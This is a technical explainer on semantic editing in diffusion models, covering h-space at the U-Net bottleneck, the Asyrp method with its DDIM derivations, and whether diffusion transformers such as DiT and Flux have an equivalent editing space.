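# The semantic latent space at the U-Net bottleneck, and whether diffusion transformers have a counterpart

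## What is the U-Net bottleneck, and what does a diffusion transformer have in its place?

A diffusion model is a neural network that generates an image by starting from random noise and removing the noise over a series of steps, anywhere from a handful to a thousand. In the early 2020s, nearly all such models used a U-Net, a network that narrows to a small middle layer and then widens again. Kwon, Jeong and Uh (2022), in *Diffusion Models Already Have a Semantic Latent Space*, showed that this middle layer, the U-Net bottleneck, is an unusually good place to edit the picture. Adding a certain array of numbers to the layer's activations (the values it computes for a given input) makes the face in the picture smile, and adding the same array while the model generates a different face makes that face smile too. They called the space of these activations, taken over all the denoising steps,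 h-space.

Newer image generators mostly use transformers, the architecture behind language models. According to *Scaling Diffusion Transformers Efficiently via μP* (2025), they have replaced the U-Net as the backbone of advanced diffusion models. A standard diffusion transformer has no layer narrower than the others, so it has no obvious counterpart to the bottleneck. Researchers have proposed several substitutes: the middle blocks, the outputs of the attention layers, the activations passed from block to block, and the text inputs. Judging these substitutes requires some knowledge of what each kind of network does at a denoising step, and the same set of tests for each.

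### One denoising step

Training starts from a clean image x_0 and mixes it with random Gaussian noise n:

x_t = √α_t · x_0 + √(1 − α_t) · n

The timestep t runs from 0 (clean) to T (pure noise), with T commonly 1,000, while α_t falls from about 1 to about 0. The network receives x_t and t and learns to predict the added noise n by minimising the squared difference between n and its prediction, ε. This objective has no term for smiles, ages or middle layers, so it was surprising to find an orderly editing space inside the trained network.

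Generation runs the other way, from t = T down to 0. At each step the network predicts the noise, and a fixed formula uses the prediction to compute a slightly cleaner image. The formula that matters most here is DDIM (short for denoising diffusion implicit model). In the notation of Haas, Huberman-Spiegelglas and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models*, and without the optional random term, it reads:

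P_t = (x_t − √(1 − α_t) · ε) / √α_t

D_t = √(1 − α_{t−1}) · ε

x_{t−1} = √α_{t−1} · P_t + D_t

P_t is the predicted clean image, found by solving the first equation for x_0 with the network's predicted noise in place of the true noise. D_t is the "direction pointing to x_t", which puts most of the noise back. Suppose α_t is 0.25 and the next value is 0.36. The noisy image is then 0.5 times the clean image plus 0.87 times the noise. The sampler subtracts the predicted noise to get P_t, then adds 0.6 times P_t to 0.8 times the same predicted noise. This gives a slightly cleaner image, which goes back into the network for the next step. Since P_t and D_t both depend on ε, a change inside the network normally alters both. Asyrp, the editing method of Kwon and colleagues, alters P_t and leaves D_t unchanged.

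Without the random term, sampling is deterministic and can be run backwards. Starting from a photograph, the reverse calculation finds a noise array x_T from which the model regenerates that photograph almost exactly, so one can edit real photographs as well as generated ones. Early steps determine an image's overall content and late steps fill in fine detail, so Kwon and colleagues apply their edits only during an early range of steps, called the editing interval.

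Flux, the transformer that comes up most often in what follows, uses a related recipe called rectified flow. Its maker, Black Forest Labs, released the model in August 2024 without a technical description of its architecture or training, and Greenberg (2025), in *Demystifying Flux Architecture*, reconstructed the architecture from the public source code. In rectified flow, a noisy image is a weighted average of noise n and clean image x, z_t = (1 − t) · n + t · x, where t runs from 0 for noise to 1 for the clean image (the reverse of the convention above). The network predicts the velocity v = x − n, which points straight from noise to image, and the sampler takes small steps along it. As in DDIM, the prediction can be split into a predicted clean image, z_t + (1 − t) · v, and predicted noise, z_t − t · v. An edit that works on the predicted clean image in a DDIM model can therefore be translated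 directly to Flux, so the training recipe alone doesn't prevent Flux from having a counterpart of h-space.

### The U-Net and its middle

A U-Net takes in a noisy image and returns the predicted noise as an array of the same shape. In the network that Kwon and colleagues diagram, the input is a 256×256 image with three colour channels, or 196,608 numbers. The first layer keeps the 256×256 grid and computes 128 channels at each position, about 8.4 million numbers. Later layers repeatedly halve the grid's width and height until it is 8×8, while the number of channels rises to 512. The deepest layer therefore has 512×8×8, or 32,768 numbers, a sixth as many as the input. Each position on the 8×8 grid corresponds to a 32×32 block of pixels. Haas and colleagues give the same dimensions for the deepest layer of the model they used, which Google had trained on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs.

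The second half of the network doubles the grid's height and width at each stage until it is back at 256×256. Long skip connections carry the activations from each stage in the shrinking half directly to the stage of the same size in the growing half, which uses them alongside the activations coming up from the middle.

A U-Net that predicts noise needs skip connections because noise can't be compressed. The output has 196,608 separate values, nearly all of them random, and the 32,768 numbers at the bottleneck can't hold that much information. The exact noise therefore has to travel over the skip connections, which leaves the bottleneck free for things a coarse grid can hold, such as what is in the picture and roughly where. This argument makes it plausible that the bottleneck carries meaning, but doesn't prove it, let alone guarantee that the meaning is arranged in convenient directions.

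Kwon and colleagues chose the layer for similar reasons. It has the smallest grid, it comes just before the grid starts growing again, and no skip connection feeds into it. They assumed it was suitable, then tried the other layers too.

H-space is large even though the bottleneck layer is narrow, because the network computes a new 8×8 grid at each step and a point in h-space is the whole sequence of grids. The grids from six steps contain as many numbers as the image, and those from a thousand steps contain nearly 33 million. An edit that needed a different array at every step could therefore adjust a great many numbers, which is one reason to ask later whether a single array works for all the steps.

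### The diffusion transformer

Peebles and Xie (2022), in *Scalable Diffusion Models with Transformers*, replaced the U-Net with a transformer to find out how much the U-Net's shape mattered. Their largest model outperformed the earlier U-Net diffusion models on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and they concluded that the U-Net's built-in structure "is *not* crucial" to performance. That finding concerns image quality, so it doesn't settle whether diffusion transformers keep the editing properties of the bottleneck.

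Peebles and Xie's diffusion transformer (DiT) works on compressed images rather than pixels. A separate autoencoder, which they took ready-made from Stable Diffusion, first compresses a 256×256 image to a 32×32 grid with four channels, or 4,096 numbers. Researchers call this compressed image a latent, but it is unrelated to h-space, the "semantic latent space" of the U-Net. The DiT denoises the latent, and the autoencoder's decoder turns the result back into pixels.

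The first layer cuts the latent into patches. If each patch covers 2×2 positions, there are 256 patches, and a linear map turns each into a vector of 1,152 numbers, called a token. Each of the model's 28 blocks takes in and outputs 256 tokens of this width, so the shape stays the same from block to block.

Inside a block two things happen in turn. An attention layer lets the tokens exchange information: for every token it computes a set of weights over all the tokens, and returns the weighted sum of vectors derived from them. Then a small two-layer network, the MLP (multilayer perceptron), processes each token separately. Neither layer overwrites the token. Each adds its output to it:

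X ← X + g₁ · Attention(s₁ · norm(X) + b₁)

X ← X + g₂ · MLP(s₂ · norm(X) + b₂)

X is the residual stream, the running activation of all the tokens, and "norm" rescales each token to a standard size. The scales s, shifts b and gates g are the modulation, which a small network inside each block computes from the timestep and, in this first DiT, from the class of object to be drawn. All tokens in a block get the same scales, shifts and gates, so modulation can change how the model treats the whole image but cannot by itself single out one corner. Peebles and Xie initialise the gates at zero, so each block passes the stream through unchanged at first and contributes gradually as training proceeds. After the last block, a final linear map converts each token into the predicted noise for its patch.

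Because each block only adds to the stream, the stream at any depth is the sum of the original patch vectors and everything the attention and MLP layers have added so far. *DifFRACT* (2026) uses this sum to trace computations through Flux, with the timestep fixed, which makes the gates constant. *Chipmunk* (Silveria, Govande and Fu, 2025) extends the sum to the whole path from noise to image, breaking it into scaled vectors that are each the output of an attention or MLP layer.

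The sum can be misleading, though, because each term depends on the terms before it. If an experimenter adds a vector after block 10, it goes straight to the output as one more term, but it also changes what blocks 11 to 28 compute. It is usually unclear in advance which effect will be larger.

### Flux

Flux works on the same principle, but it is larger and also takes text as input. The model card for Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.1 [dev]*, the version with public weights that most researchers use, lists 12 billion parameters.

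The prompt enters the network by two routes. One text encoder, T5, turns it into a sequence of 512 text tokens, which pass through the network alongside the image tokens. Another, CLIP, condenses the whole prompt into one vector, which goes into the modulation. *FluxSpace*, a paper on editing images in Flux, gives the modulation vector as m = c_pool + t_emb + g_emb, where the terms represent the pooled prompt, the timestep, and the guidance scale, a setting for how much weight the prompt gets. According to *SHIFT* (2026), another Flux editing paper, the text tokens carry the detailed content of the prompt, and the pooled vector conditions the image globally.

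Flux has 57 blocks. The first 19 are joint blocks, in which text tokens and image tokens have separate weights and separate residual streams. They interact only in the attention layer, where every token can attend to every other. Each set then goes through its own MLP. The remaining 38 are single-stream blocks, which join text and image tokens into one sequence and process them all with the same weights. Greenberg also notes that the MLP in a joint block works on the result of the attention layer, whereas in a single-stream block the two run in parallel on the same input. Other models combine blocks differently. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, for instance, has 24 blocks, all of them joint.

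Flux's image stream holds 48 times as many numbers as the latent that enters the network. The autoencoder shrinks the image by a factor of 8 in each direction and keeps 16 channels, so a 1024×1024 image becomes a 128×128×16 latent, or 262,144 numbers. Grouping the latent into 2×2 patches gives a 64×64 grid of 4,096 image tokens, each built from 2×2×16 = 64 numbers. The network widens each token to 3,072 numbers, so the image stream holds 4,096 × 3,072 = 12,582,912 numbers after every block, four times the number of colour values in the finished picture. The 512 text tokens add another 1.6 million.

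The published settings support this. A copy of the FLUX.1-dev configuration that chengzeyi uploaded lists 19 layers, 38 single layers, and 24 attention heads of 128 numbers each, or 3,072 in total. It also lists a patch size of 1 and 64 input channels, because it gives the channel count after the grouping into 2×2 patches. A configuration for a Flux-type model on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, describes the same tokens with a patch size of 2 and 16 channels, the count before grouping.

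### Two senses of "bottleneck"

The word "bottleneck" conflates two properties that often occur together. A layer can be narrow, so that little information fits through it, and it can be unavoidable, so that everything reaching the output must pass through it. The middle layer of an autoencoder has both properties. In *The Evolving Nature of Latent Spaces*, Schaerf (2025) gives the example of a network that compresses an image into three numbers and rebuilds it from them. She argues that a latent space, in the strict sense, is a compact layer that determines the whole output.

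The U-Net bottleneck is narrow, and skip connections carry information around it. Haas and colleagues therefore note that h-space does not completely describe the image. In a plain DiT, by contrast, the boundary between layers is very wide and nothing bypasses it, so block 15 gets all its information about the image from block 14's output.

| Network | Numbers in the input | Numbers in the middle | Middle relative to input | Can image information go round the middle? |
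|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA U-Net, 256 pixels | 196,608 | 32,768 | one sixth | yes, over long skip connections |
| DiT-XL with 2×2 patches, 256 pixels | 4,096 | 294,912 | 72 times | no |
| Flux, 1024 pixels | 262,144 | 12,582,912 (image tokens) | 48 times | only by way of the text tokens |

"Unavoidable" needs some qualification even for the transformers. The modulation enters every block, so information about the prompt can reach block 40 of Flux without passing through block 39. An edit to the image tokens alone leaves the text tokens unchanged, and later blocks may use them to pull the image back toward the original prompt. The sampler also computes the next noisy image as a weighted sum of the network's prediction and the current noisy image, so the current image contributes to the next one without going through the network. This is equally true of U-Nets.

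Some of the proposed substitutes are neither narrow nor unavoidable. The attention output, which an attention layer computes for a token before adding it to the stream, is as wide as the stream, and the stream itself bypasses it. The middle of U-ViT, a transformer with long skip connections between its shallow and deep layers, is also wide and avoidable. Judged by structure alone, neither kind of network has a complete bottleneck, since the U-Net's is narrow but avoidable and the transformer's stream is unavoidable but wide. Narrowness may be what makes h-space work, by forcing the network to store meaning compactly. It may also have little to do with it, in which case many layers would serve. Experiments are needed to tell which is true, because the architecture diagrams don't show it.

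### The tests

The question matters beyond photo editing. Researchers often train a small classifier to read an attribute, such as age, from a network's activations. If the classifier succeeds, the activations contain that information, but the network may not use it. Researchers can test whether it does by changing the activations and observing the effect on the picture, provided they make the change in a suitable place. If a change at some layer has no effect, the network may not represent the attribute there, or the information may have reached the output by another path. If a change has a large effect, it may have altered the attribute or only disrupted the network. An experimenter who has not validated the place cannot tell these cases apart.

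The papers by Kwon et al. and Haas et al. provide six tests in total. Here, an editing direction is a vector (or an array of the same shape as the layer) that changes one attribute of the image when added to an activation.

1. Same effect on all images. Find a direction on one image, or average it over a few, and add it to others. The same attribute should change in each. Kwon and colleagues call this homogeneity.
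2. Proportional strength. Multiply the direction by a number. Twice the direction should give more of the attribute, and a negative multiple should give its opposite, even if the search for the direction never used negative values.
3. Combination of edits. Add two directions together. Both attributes should change, and neither should spoil the other.
4. Preserved quality. The edited image should look as real as the unedited one.
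5. Stability across timesteps. Replace the separate arrays for each denoising step by their average. The edit should come out much the same.
6. Comparison with random directions. Add a random vector of the same length. It should not produce the attribute.

The first test matters most, because an editing direction that has to be recomputed for each image is little evidence of how the network organises its activations in general. A direction that stays the same for every image and prompt is called a steering vector, and a large part of the dispute is about whether transformers have good ones. The first test doesn't detect entanglement, where a direction consistently changes an unintended attribute along with the intended one, such as making every face younger as well as making it smile. Detecting this requires measuring the attributes that were supposed to stay the same.

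Kwon and colleagues add random noise to show that the space is robust, meaning that pictures stay realistic when the activations move some distance in an arbitrary direction. Haas and colleagues use random directions as a control, matched in length to the directions they found, to show that the found directions have a special effect. This second use is the more demanding test, and the list above refers to it. The lengths must match because a large enough push at almost any layer will change the picture somehow. If the only evidence for a proposed editing space is successful edits, without this control, the results may be due to the size of the push.

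## How does Asyrp edit an image through the bottleneck?

Asyrp, short for asymmetric reverse process, keeps a trained diffusion model's weights fixed and adds an array, Δh_t, to the bottleneck activations during the early denoising steps. A small second network, which the user trains once per attribute, supplies Δh_t. The process is asymmetric because the sampler computes P_t, the predicted clean image, from the altered noise prediction, but computes D_t, the term that puts most of the noise back, from the unaltered one. Kwon and colleagues chose this design after rejecting two simpler ones.

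### Editing the noise directly

Kwon and colleagues reject adjusting the starting noise x_T to add a smile, because this distorts the image or makes the wrong change. They cite *DiffusionCLIP* (Kim, Kwon and Ye, 2021), which found fine-tuning the model more effective than modifying the noise. DiffusionCLIP therefore retrains the whole network for every attribute, which Asyrp is meant to avoid. Usable directions exist among the starting noises, but they are hard to find. Haas and colleagues needed more than 200 labelled examples to find a smile direction for x_T, but only a few in h-space.

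The other simple option is to replace the network's predicted noise ε with ε + Δε at every step. Kwon and colleagues argue in their Theorem 1 that this has almost no effect, because the changes to P_t and D_t nearly cancel.

### Theorem 1

The sampler subtracts any extra predicted noise when it computes P_t, and adds it back in D_t. The next noise level is only slightly lower than the current one, so the sampler puts back almost as much as it took away. Substituting ε + Δε into the DDIM formula gives the change in the next image:

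Δx_{t−1} = [ −√α_{t−1} · √(1 − α_t) / √α_t + √(1 − α_{t−1}) ] · Δε

The first term in the brackets comes from P_t and the second from D_t. Let β_t be the share of the variance that the noising process replaces with fresh noise at timestep t, so that α_t = α_{t−1}(1 − β_t). The bracket then simplifies to

[ √(1 − α_t − β_t) − √(1 − α_t) ] / √(1 − β_t)

which goes to zero as β_t does. The proof takes 0.001 as an example of the largest β_t and concludes that the change is negligible. The table gives the coefficient on Δε for a step of that size and for a much coarser one, both starting at α_t = 0.5.

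| Step | Through P_t | Through D_t | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0.001 (α from 0.50 to 0.5005) | −0.7075 | +0.7068 | −0.0007 |
| Coarse step (α from 0.50 to 0.55) | −0.742 | +0.671 | −0.071 |

Shifting P_t alone has about a thousand times the effect of shifting both terms in the fine step, and about ten times the effect in the coarse step. The cancellation therefore depends on how finely the sampler divides the run, and Asyrp trains with only 40 steps. Even a full run of 1,000 steps can't keep β at 0.001 or below throughout, because α_T would then be at least 0.999^1000, or 0.37, which is far from pure noise.

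### Does the cancellation prevent editing?

The algebra is correct for a single step, but it doesn't follow that the final image stays the same. Kim and colleagues give a form of the DDIM update that makes it easy to add up the steps:

x_{t−1}/√α_{t−1} − x_t/√α_t = (r_{t−1} − r_t) · ε, where r_t = √(1/α_t − 1)

Suppose an experimenter adds the same Δε at every step from α = 0.5 to the clean image at α = 1. Over this range r falls from 1 to 0, so the contributions add up to −Δε if the altered images don't affect the network's later predictions. The total is the same for ten steps as for the roughly 693 that β = 0.001 would require, because each contribution gets smaller as the number of steps grows. In practice the altered images do affect those predictions, which may amplify or remove the change.

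Kwon and colleagues support the theorem with an experiment in which they add random noise to both terms and get back an image that looks identical to the original. Random noise is an easy case for the theorem because a denoising network is trained to remove it, and much of it averages out if the experimenter draws it afresh at each step. The network isn't trained to remove a push toward a smile, and that push doesn't average out when it is applied at every step.

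Classifier-free guidance, the standard way of making a model follow its prompt, is a counterexample to the stronger reading of the theorem, that symmetric shifts have no effect on the final image. The network predicts the noise twice, once with the prompt (ε_c) and once without (ε_u), and the sampler uses ε_u + w(ε_c − ε_u), where w is the guidance scale. The prompt therefore changes the image by shifting the unprompted prediction by w(ε_c − ε_u), and this shift is symmetric because DDIM uses the shifted prediction in both P_t and D_t.

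Chung, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *CFG++*, made guidance asymmetric in the same way as Asyrp, with the guided prediction in P_t and the unprompted one in D_t. They then looked for the ordinary guidance scale that gave the most similar images from the same starting noise. At 50 steps, an asymmetric scale of 1.0 matched an ordinary scale of about 12.5. They also derived the exact conversion for one step, the ratio of the two coefficients in the theorem. For the coarse step in the table, this ratio is 0.742/0.071, or about 10.5, close to the scale they found by matching images. With a different solver and 20 network evaluations, an asymmetric scale of 1.0 matched an ordinary scale of 5, which fits the prediction that coarser steps cancel less.

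Because this ratio varies from step to step, making the update asymmetric also changes how the strength of an edit is distributed across the steps. *Towards a Golden Classifier-Free Guidance Path via Foresight Fixed Point Iterations* (Wang, Mao and colleagues, 2025) describes both kinds of guidance as one operation with two strength schedules, and attributes the greater stability of the asymmetric kind to its steadier strength in the early steps. Asymmetric guidance also improves image quality slightly. At the strongest matched setting, Chung and colleagues report an FID (a distance between the statistics of generated and real images, where lower is better) of 20.88, against 21.23 for ordinary guidance.

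The most direct evidence comes from Haas and colleagues, who edit in h-space by adding Δh_t to the bottleneck and using the resulting prediction in both terms. Their edits work. When they compared the two procedures on the same directions, Asyrp made the edits stronger, but adjusting the scale of the direction gave very similar images without Asyrp. The symmetric version also needs only one pass through the U-Net per step, while Asyrp needs two, one with Δh_t and one without. Most of their results use the sampler's optional random term, which shrinks D_t a little and roughly doubles the leftover coefficient in the fine step, from −0.0007 to −0.0014. The coefficient is still tiny, so the random term alone doesn't explain why their edits succeed.

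Manor and Michaeli (2024) report the same thing for sound in *Zero-Shot Unsupervised and Text-Based Audio Editing Using DDPM Inversion*. They derived both updates for edits to the predicted clean signal, found that the choice affected only the strength of the edit, and kept the symmetric one for simplicity. Michaeli is also an author of the paper by Haas and colleagues, so the confirmation is not fully independent. Even so, Sun, Guo and colleagues (2026) still give the cancellation argument in *GeoNaviDiff* as the reason Asyrp changes only P_t.

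The asymmetry in the sampler is best understood as a way to amplify small changes at the bottleneck so that they become visible. But h-space can be edited without it, and a candidate editing space in a transformer doesn't need it either.

### The asymmetric update

With the amplifier in place, shifting the predicted noise does produce the desired attribute. Kwon and colleagues found, however, that a Δε fitted to one image distorts others. They therefore moved the change from the network's output to its bottleneck:

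x_{t−1} = √α_{t−1} · P_t(ε(x_t | Δh_t)) + D_t(ε(x_t))

ε(x_t | Δh_t) is the noise the U-Net predicts when Δh_t is added to its bottleneck activations h_t. The rest of the U-Net then runs as usual, so the trained weights in its upsampling half determine how the change affects the image. D_t is "unaltered" only in the sense that this second pass leaves out Δh_t. It is still computed from the current image x_t, which already includes the edits from earlier steps.

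To find a Δh_t that produces a smile, Asyrp needs a score for how much an image has moved toward "smiling". It gets one from CLIP, a pair of networks that map images and texts to vectors in a shared space, where matching images and texts lie close together. Let ΔT be the vector from the text "face" to the text "smiling face", and ΔI the vector from the original image to the edited one. The directional CLIP loss is

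L_direction = 1 − (ΔI · ΔT) / (‖ΔI‖ ‖ΔT‖)

The directional loss is 0 if the image's CLIP vector moved in the same direction as the text's, 1 if it moved at right angles and 2 if it moved the opposite way. A simpler loss would pull every edited image toward the vector for "smiling face". Kim and colleagues prefer the directional loss because the simpler one tends to reduce diversity and is easier to satisfy with changes that bring the image closer to the text in CLIP's space without producing the attribute.

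The directional loss ignores how far the image moves and what else changes, so Asyrp adds a penalty on the difference between the edited and original predictions:

L = λ_CLIP · L_direction + λ_recon · |P_t(edited) − P_t(original)|

Both loss terms use the predicted clean image, so training gets a signal at every step of the editing interval. Kwon and colleagues vary the weights by task, setting λ_CLIP to 0.8 for most facial attributes and to 1.5 or more for dogs. They usually set λ_recon to three times the CLIP similarity of the two prompts, so the reconstruction penalty is weaker for edits that have to change more. This gives 2.70 for a smile and 2.00 for turning a face into a Pixar character.

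### The network that produces Δh_t

Optimising a separate Δh_t directly for every timestep takes many iterations and a carefully chosen learning rate. Kwon and colleagues instead train a small network, f_t, that computes Δh_t from the bottleneck activations and the timestep. It has two 1×1 convolutions with 512 channels each. A 1×1 convolution applies the same linear map at every position of the grid, so the two together have about 524,000 weights.

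Training begins by running DDIM backwards on 1,000 images to find their starting noises. The model then denoises each one twice, with and without the edit. At each step of the editing interval, f_t outputs Δh_t, the frozen U-Net computes the edited prediction, and f_t is updated using the loss on the two predicted clean images. One pass over the 1,000 samples, with 40 denoising steps per run, takes about 20 minutes on three RTX 3090 graphics cards. For attributes far from the training data, such as "Neanderthal", Kwon and colleagues start from random noise instead of real photographs. This permits larger changes but preserves less of the original content.

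Asyrp takes an hour of graphics-card time per attribute, whereas Kim and colleagues report one to seven minutes on a single card for fine-tuning a whole model, though with different hardware and settings. Asyrp's advantage is that it leaves the original model intact, so one copy can serve every attribute, and the user can combine attributes by adding their Δh_t arrays.

A network trained on 40 steps can also edit a run of 1,000 if the user multiplies its output by 40/1,000. This correction is needed because of the asymmetry. When the shift enters P_t alone, each step contributes about the same amount however fine the steps are, so 25 times as many steps would produce about 25 times the edit. If the shift entered both terms, its total effect would hardly depend on the number of steps, as the sum above shows. The longer run gives cleaner images but takes about 40 seconds per image instead of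 1.5.

Because f_t takes h_t as input, it can output a different Δh_t for each image. Asyrp could therefore add smiles successfully even if no single Δh_t worked for every face, so its ordinary use is only limited evidence for a shared smile direction. Kwon and colleagues addressed this with a separate homogeneity test.

Sun and colleagues object that Asyrp needs a new f_t for each attribute, and that simply adding Δh_t to h_t changes the overall size of the bottleneck activations. For example, if Δh_t is at right angles to h_t and half as long, the sum is about 12 percent longer than h_t. The size of the bottleneck activations normally correlates with that of the skip-connection activations, and Sun and colleagues cite earlier work in which breaking this correlation produced visible artifacts.

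### When the edit is applied

Asyrp divides the run into three phases: editing, ordinary denoising, and denoising with added randomness. It sets the boundaries with LPIPS, which uses the activations of an image-recognition network to measure how different two images look to a person.

The editing interval runs from t = T down to a timestep t_edit. If it is too short, the attribute barely appears, and if it is too long, the image degrades. The predicted clean image P_t looks little like the final image x at first, and the distance LPIPS(x, P_t) falls as denoising proceeds. Kwon and colleagues end the interval where this distance reaches 0.33, because by then P_t shows nearly all the visual attributes of x. They chose this value by trial and then used it on all five datasets.

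The method sets the threshold to 0.33 times the CLIP similarity between the two prompts, so larger changes get a longer editing interval. "Face" and "smiling face" have a similarity of 0.899, so the threshold is 0.30 and editing stops at t = 513, just under halfway through a run of 1,000 steps. For a self-portrait by Frida Kahlo, the similarity is 0.443, so the threshold falls to 0.15 and editing continues to t = 321.

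The last phase, which Kwon and colleagues call quality boosting, reduces the visible noise that DDIM leaves in the picture. Adding fresh random noise in the late steps helps the network remove what is left, but starting too early would change the content. Boosting starts when LPIPS(x, x_t), the distance between the final picture and the noisy image itself, reaches 1.2. This happens at t = 167 for the face model and t = 293 for the church model. The exact threshold matters much less than the one for editing.

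Kwon and colleagues found the same slight noise in unedited DDIM reconstructions, so the bottleneck edit isn't its main cause. They used boosting in every experiment except the one that tests it, so the quality of their published images reflects both the boosting and the edit. This matters when comparing those images with ones from methods that don't use boosting.

### How other layers compared

Kwon and colleagues checked their choice of layer by also training f_t at the other layers of the U-Net, tuning the loss weights for each. They number the layers in the order the network runs them, and the bottleneck is layer 8. Edits at layers 1 to 6 hardly changed the picture. Edits at layers 7 and 9 produced the desired attribute, but good loss weights were hard to find. From layer 10 onward, the images had severe artifacts.

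This supports the bottleneck as the most convenient layer for Asyrp, though its two neighbours also work. It is weaker evidence that the U-Net represents such attributes only at the bottleneck. The comparison shows example pictures from the training data and includes no measurements. It also uses the same kind of editing network at every layer, with a 1×1 convolution that processes each grid position separately. At the bottleneck, each position already contains information from a wide area of the image. In the early layers, a position covers far less of the face, so f_t may fail there because it can't coordinate a change across the whole mouth, even if a better-designed edit at the same layer would succeed.

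## What do the tests of h-space directions show?

Kwon and colleagues tested each property they claim for h-space, from homogeneity to stability across timesteps, but presented the results almost entirely as example images. Other researchers have since found directions by different methods, and some took measurements.

### One direction, many images

In the first test, Kwon and colleagues optimised Δh_t directly on one face, without the editing network, until the face smiled. They then added the same Δh_t while the model regenerated other photographs, and those faces smiled too. When they did the same with Δε, the shift in the predicted noise, even the best example they could find was distorted.

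In the second test, Kwon and colleagues took the arrays the network computed for 20 random images, averaged them at each timestep, and used the averages to edit other images. For attributes that are common in the training photographs, the results are almost identical to the ordinary edits. Averaging removes any tailoring of the network's output to individual faces, so that tailoring can't have mattered much. Attributes far from the training data, such as "Neanderthal", show small unexpected differences, so Kwon and colleagues kept the per-image arrays.

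Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in h-space of Pre-trained Diffusion Models*, repeated the averaging test on directions found by their own search method, again with 20 images. In the two edited photographs they show, the average gives almost the same result as the individual arrays.

These tests have the right design, because they derive a direction from some images and try it on others. But a few published face images aren't enough to tell how often a transferred direction fails.

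### Scaling, reversing and adding

Multiplying the smile array by a number between 0 and 1 gives a partial smile, which grows as the number does. A negative multiplier removes the smile. The second result is more informative, because Kwon and colleagues trained the editing network only to add smiles. They call this property linearity, but they judge it by eye, and the pictures show only that more of the array gives more of the attribute, not that doubling the array doubles the smile.

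A student group reproduced Asyrp in 2023 and published its code and results as *asyrp extension*. The group reproduced edits for attributes both present in and missing from the training data. Its smile edits change gradually as the strength goes from −1 to 1, which confirms the property by the same standard, visual inspection.

Kwon and colleagues combined edits by adding the arrays for "young", "sad" and "Neanderthal", in pairs and then all three at once, and each attribute is visible in the results. Haas and colleagues applied four directions one after another to the same face, changing its expression, pose and age, then adding glasses.

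### A single array for every step

An edit that uses a separate array at each step has many adjustable numbers. In a run of 1,000 steps, the editing interval for a smile covers nearly 490, so the arrays hold about 16 million numbers in total. Kwon and colleagues reduced these to a single array of 32,768 numbers by averaging over 20 images and then over all the steps of the interval. Adding this array at every step still produced nearly the same edits, with slight differences in details such as hair.

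The approximation gets worse as denoising proceeds, because the distance between the separate arrays and the single one gradually grows, as Kwon and colleagues measured. Attributes that are unusual for the model need a longer editing interval, so the error affects them more. Kwon and colleagues rank the single array below the separate ones for quality and suggest it mainly for its simplicity.

### The user study

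Kwon and colleagues asked 80 people to compare Asyrp with DiffusionCLIP, which retrains the whole model for each attribute. They saw 40 sets, each with an original, an Asyrp edit and a DiffusionCLIP edit. For each set, they chose which edit had better quality, which showed the attribute more naturally, and which was better overall. The church sets showed four images at once and added a question about diversity. The table gives the percentage of choices that went to Asyrp.

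| Edits | Quality | Attribute | Diversity | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces: smiling, sad | 98.4 | 88.1 | not asked | 94.9 |
| Faces: Pixar, Neanderthal | 71.6 | 59.8 | not asked | 63.1 |
| Churches: department store, ancient, wooden | 73.2 | 71.8 | 87.5 | 76.8 |

The comparison is weakest in the row where Asyrp's lead was largest, because DiffusionCLIP's developers had published no models for smiling and sad faces and Kwon and colleagues trained those themselves. In the other two rows they used the published models, and Asyrp's lead was much smaller. The quality question also asked which image was "clear and less noisy", and Asyrp's final phase, quality boosting, is meant to remove noise, so some of the preference may be for the boosting rather than the edit. Each row for faces covers only two attributes, with eight photographs for each.

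Kwon and colleagues also computed two automatic scores on 100 images per attribute. The first, directional CLIP similarity, is 1 minus the directional CLIP loss, so higher is better. Asyrp beat DiffusionCLIP on all eight attributes, for instance by 0.921 to 0.813 on smiling. Since Asyrp's training maximises this quantity, a high score mostly shows that the training worked. The second, segmentation consistency, compares the regions that a separate network finds in the image before and after the edit. DiffusionCLIP did better on all five facial attributes, with 91.4 percent against 89.0 on smiling and 89.9 against 76.5 on Pixar. Kwon and colleagues attribute the gap to shape changes that the edits are meant to make. This is plausible for a Pixar character, but both wanted and unwanted changes lower the score.

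The student project *asyrp extension* could not reproduce Kwon and colleagues' directional CLIP scores. Both of its sets of results are higher than the originals for smiling, sad and Neanderthal, and lower for tanned and Pixar. The largest gap is for Neanderthal, where the original score is 0.805 and the project got 0.913 and 0.952. These mixed results give no reason to doubt that the edits work, but they do suggest that small differences in this score mean little.

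The group then replaced the convolutions in the editing network with transformer blocks. The FID, where lower is better, fell from 89.2 to 84.3 for smiling and from 125.8 to 87.0 for Neanderthal. Some of the poor quality in Asyrp's harder edits therefore comes from its editing network and not from h-space.

These scores don't measure whether a single direction works for every image, because they all evaluate arrays that the network computed separately for each image.

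### Directions without CLIP

Asyrp uses CLIP to find its directions, and CLIP's own space is already orderly, so some of the order in h-space might come from CLIP. Haas and colleagues found directions with three methods, none of which uses CLIP, an editing network or text.

Their first method is principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of points varies the most. They generated many faces, saved the bottleneck activations of each at every timestep, and computed the principal components separately for each timestep. The first components from all the timesteps together form one editing direction, the second components form another, and so on. Several of these directions change a recognizable attribute, such as pose, gender, age or smile, although PCA uses no labels. For models of churches and bedrooms, the components were harder to interpret.

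PCA mostly finds changes to the whole face. The smile was the only local change that Haas and colleagues noticed, and none of the components closed the eyes. Their second method looks for local changes by asking which small shifts at the bottleneck alter the output most for one particular image. Let J_t be the matrix of derivatives of the predicted noise with respect to the bottleneck activations:

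J_t = ∂ε / ∂h_t = U Σ Vᵀ

The right-hand side is the singular value decomposition. The columns of V are orthogonal directions at the bottleneck, and the entries of Σ measure how strongly the output responds to each. The predicted clean image depends on h_t only through the predicted noise, so the directions that change the noise the most also change that image the most.

For the face model, J_t has 196,608 rows and 32,768 columns, or 6.4 billion entries, so it is impractical to compute in full. Haas and colleagues find its leading directions by power iteration. They start from a random vector v, replace it with J_tᵀJ_t v, rescale it, and repeat. Each multiplication stretches v most along the direction with the largest response, until v points along that direction. Automatic differentiation can compute J_t v and then J_tᵀ(J_t v) without storing J_t. To find a change in one region, such as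 the mouth, they set the rest of the output to zero before taking derivatives.

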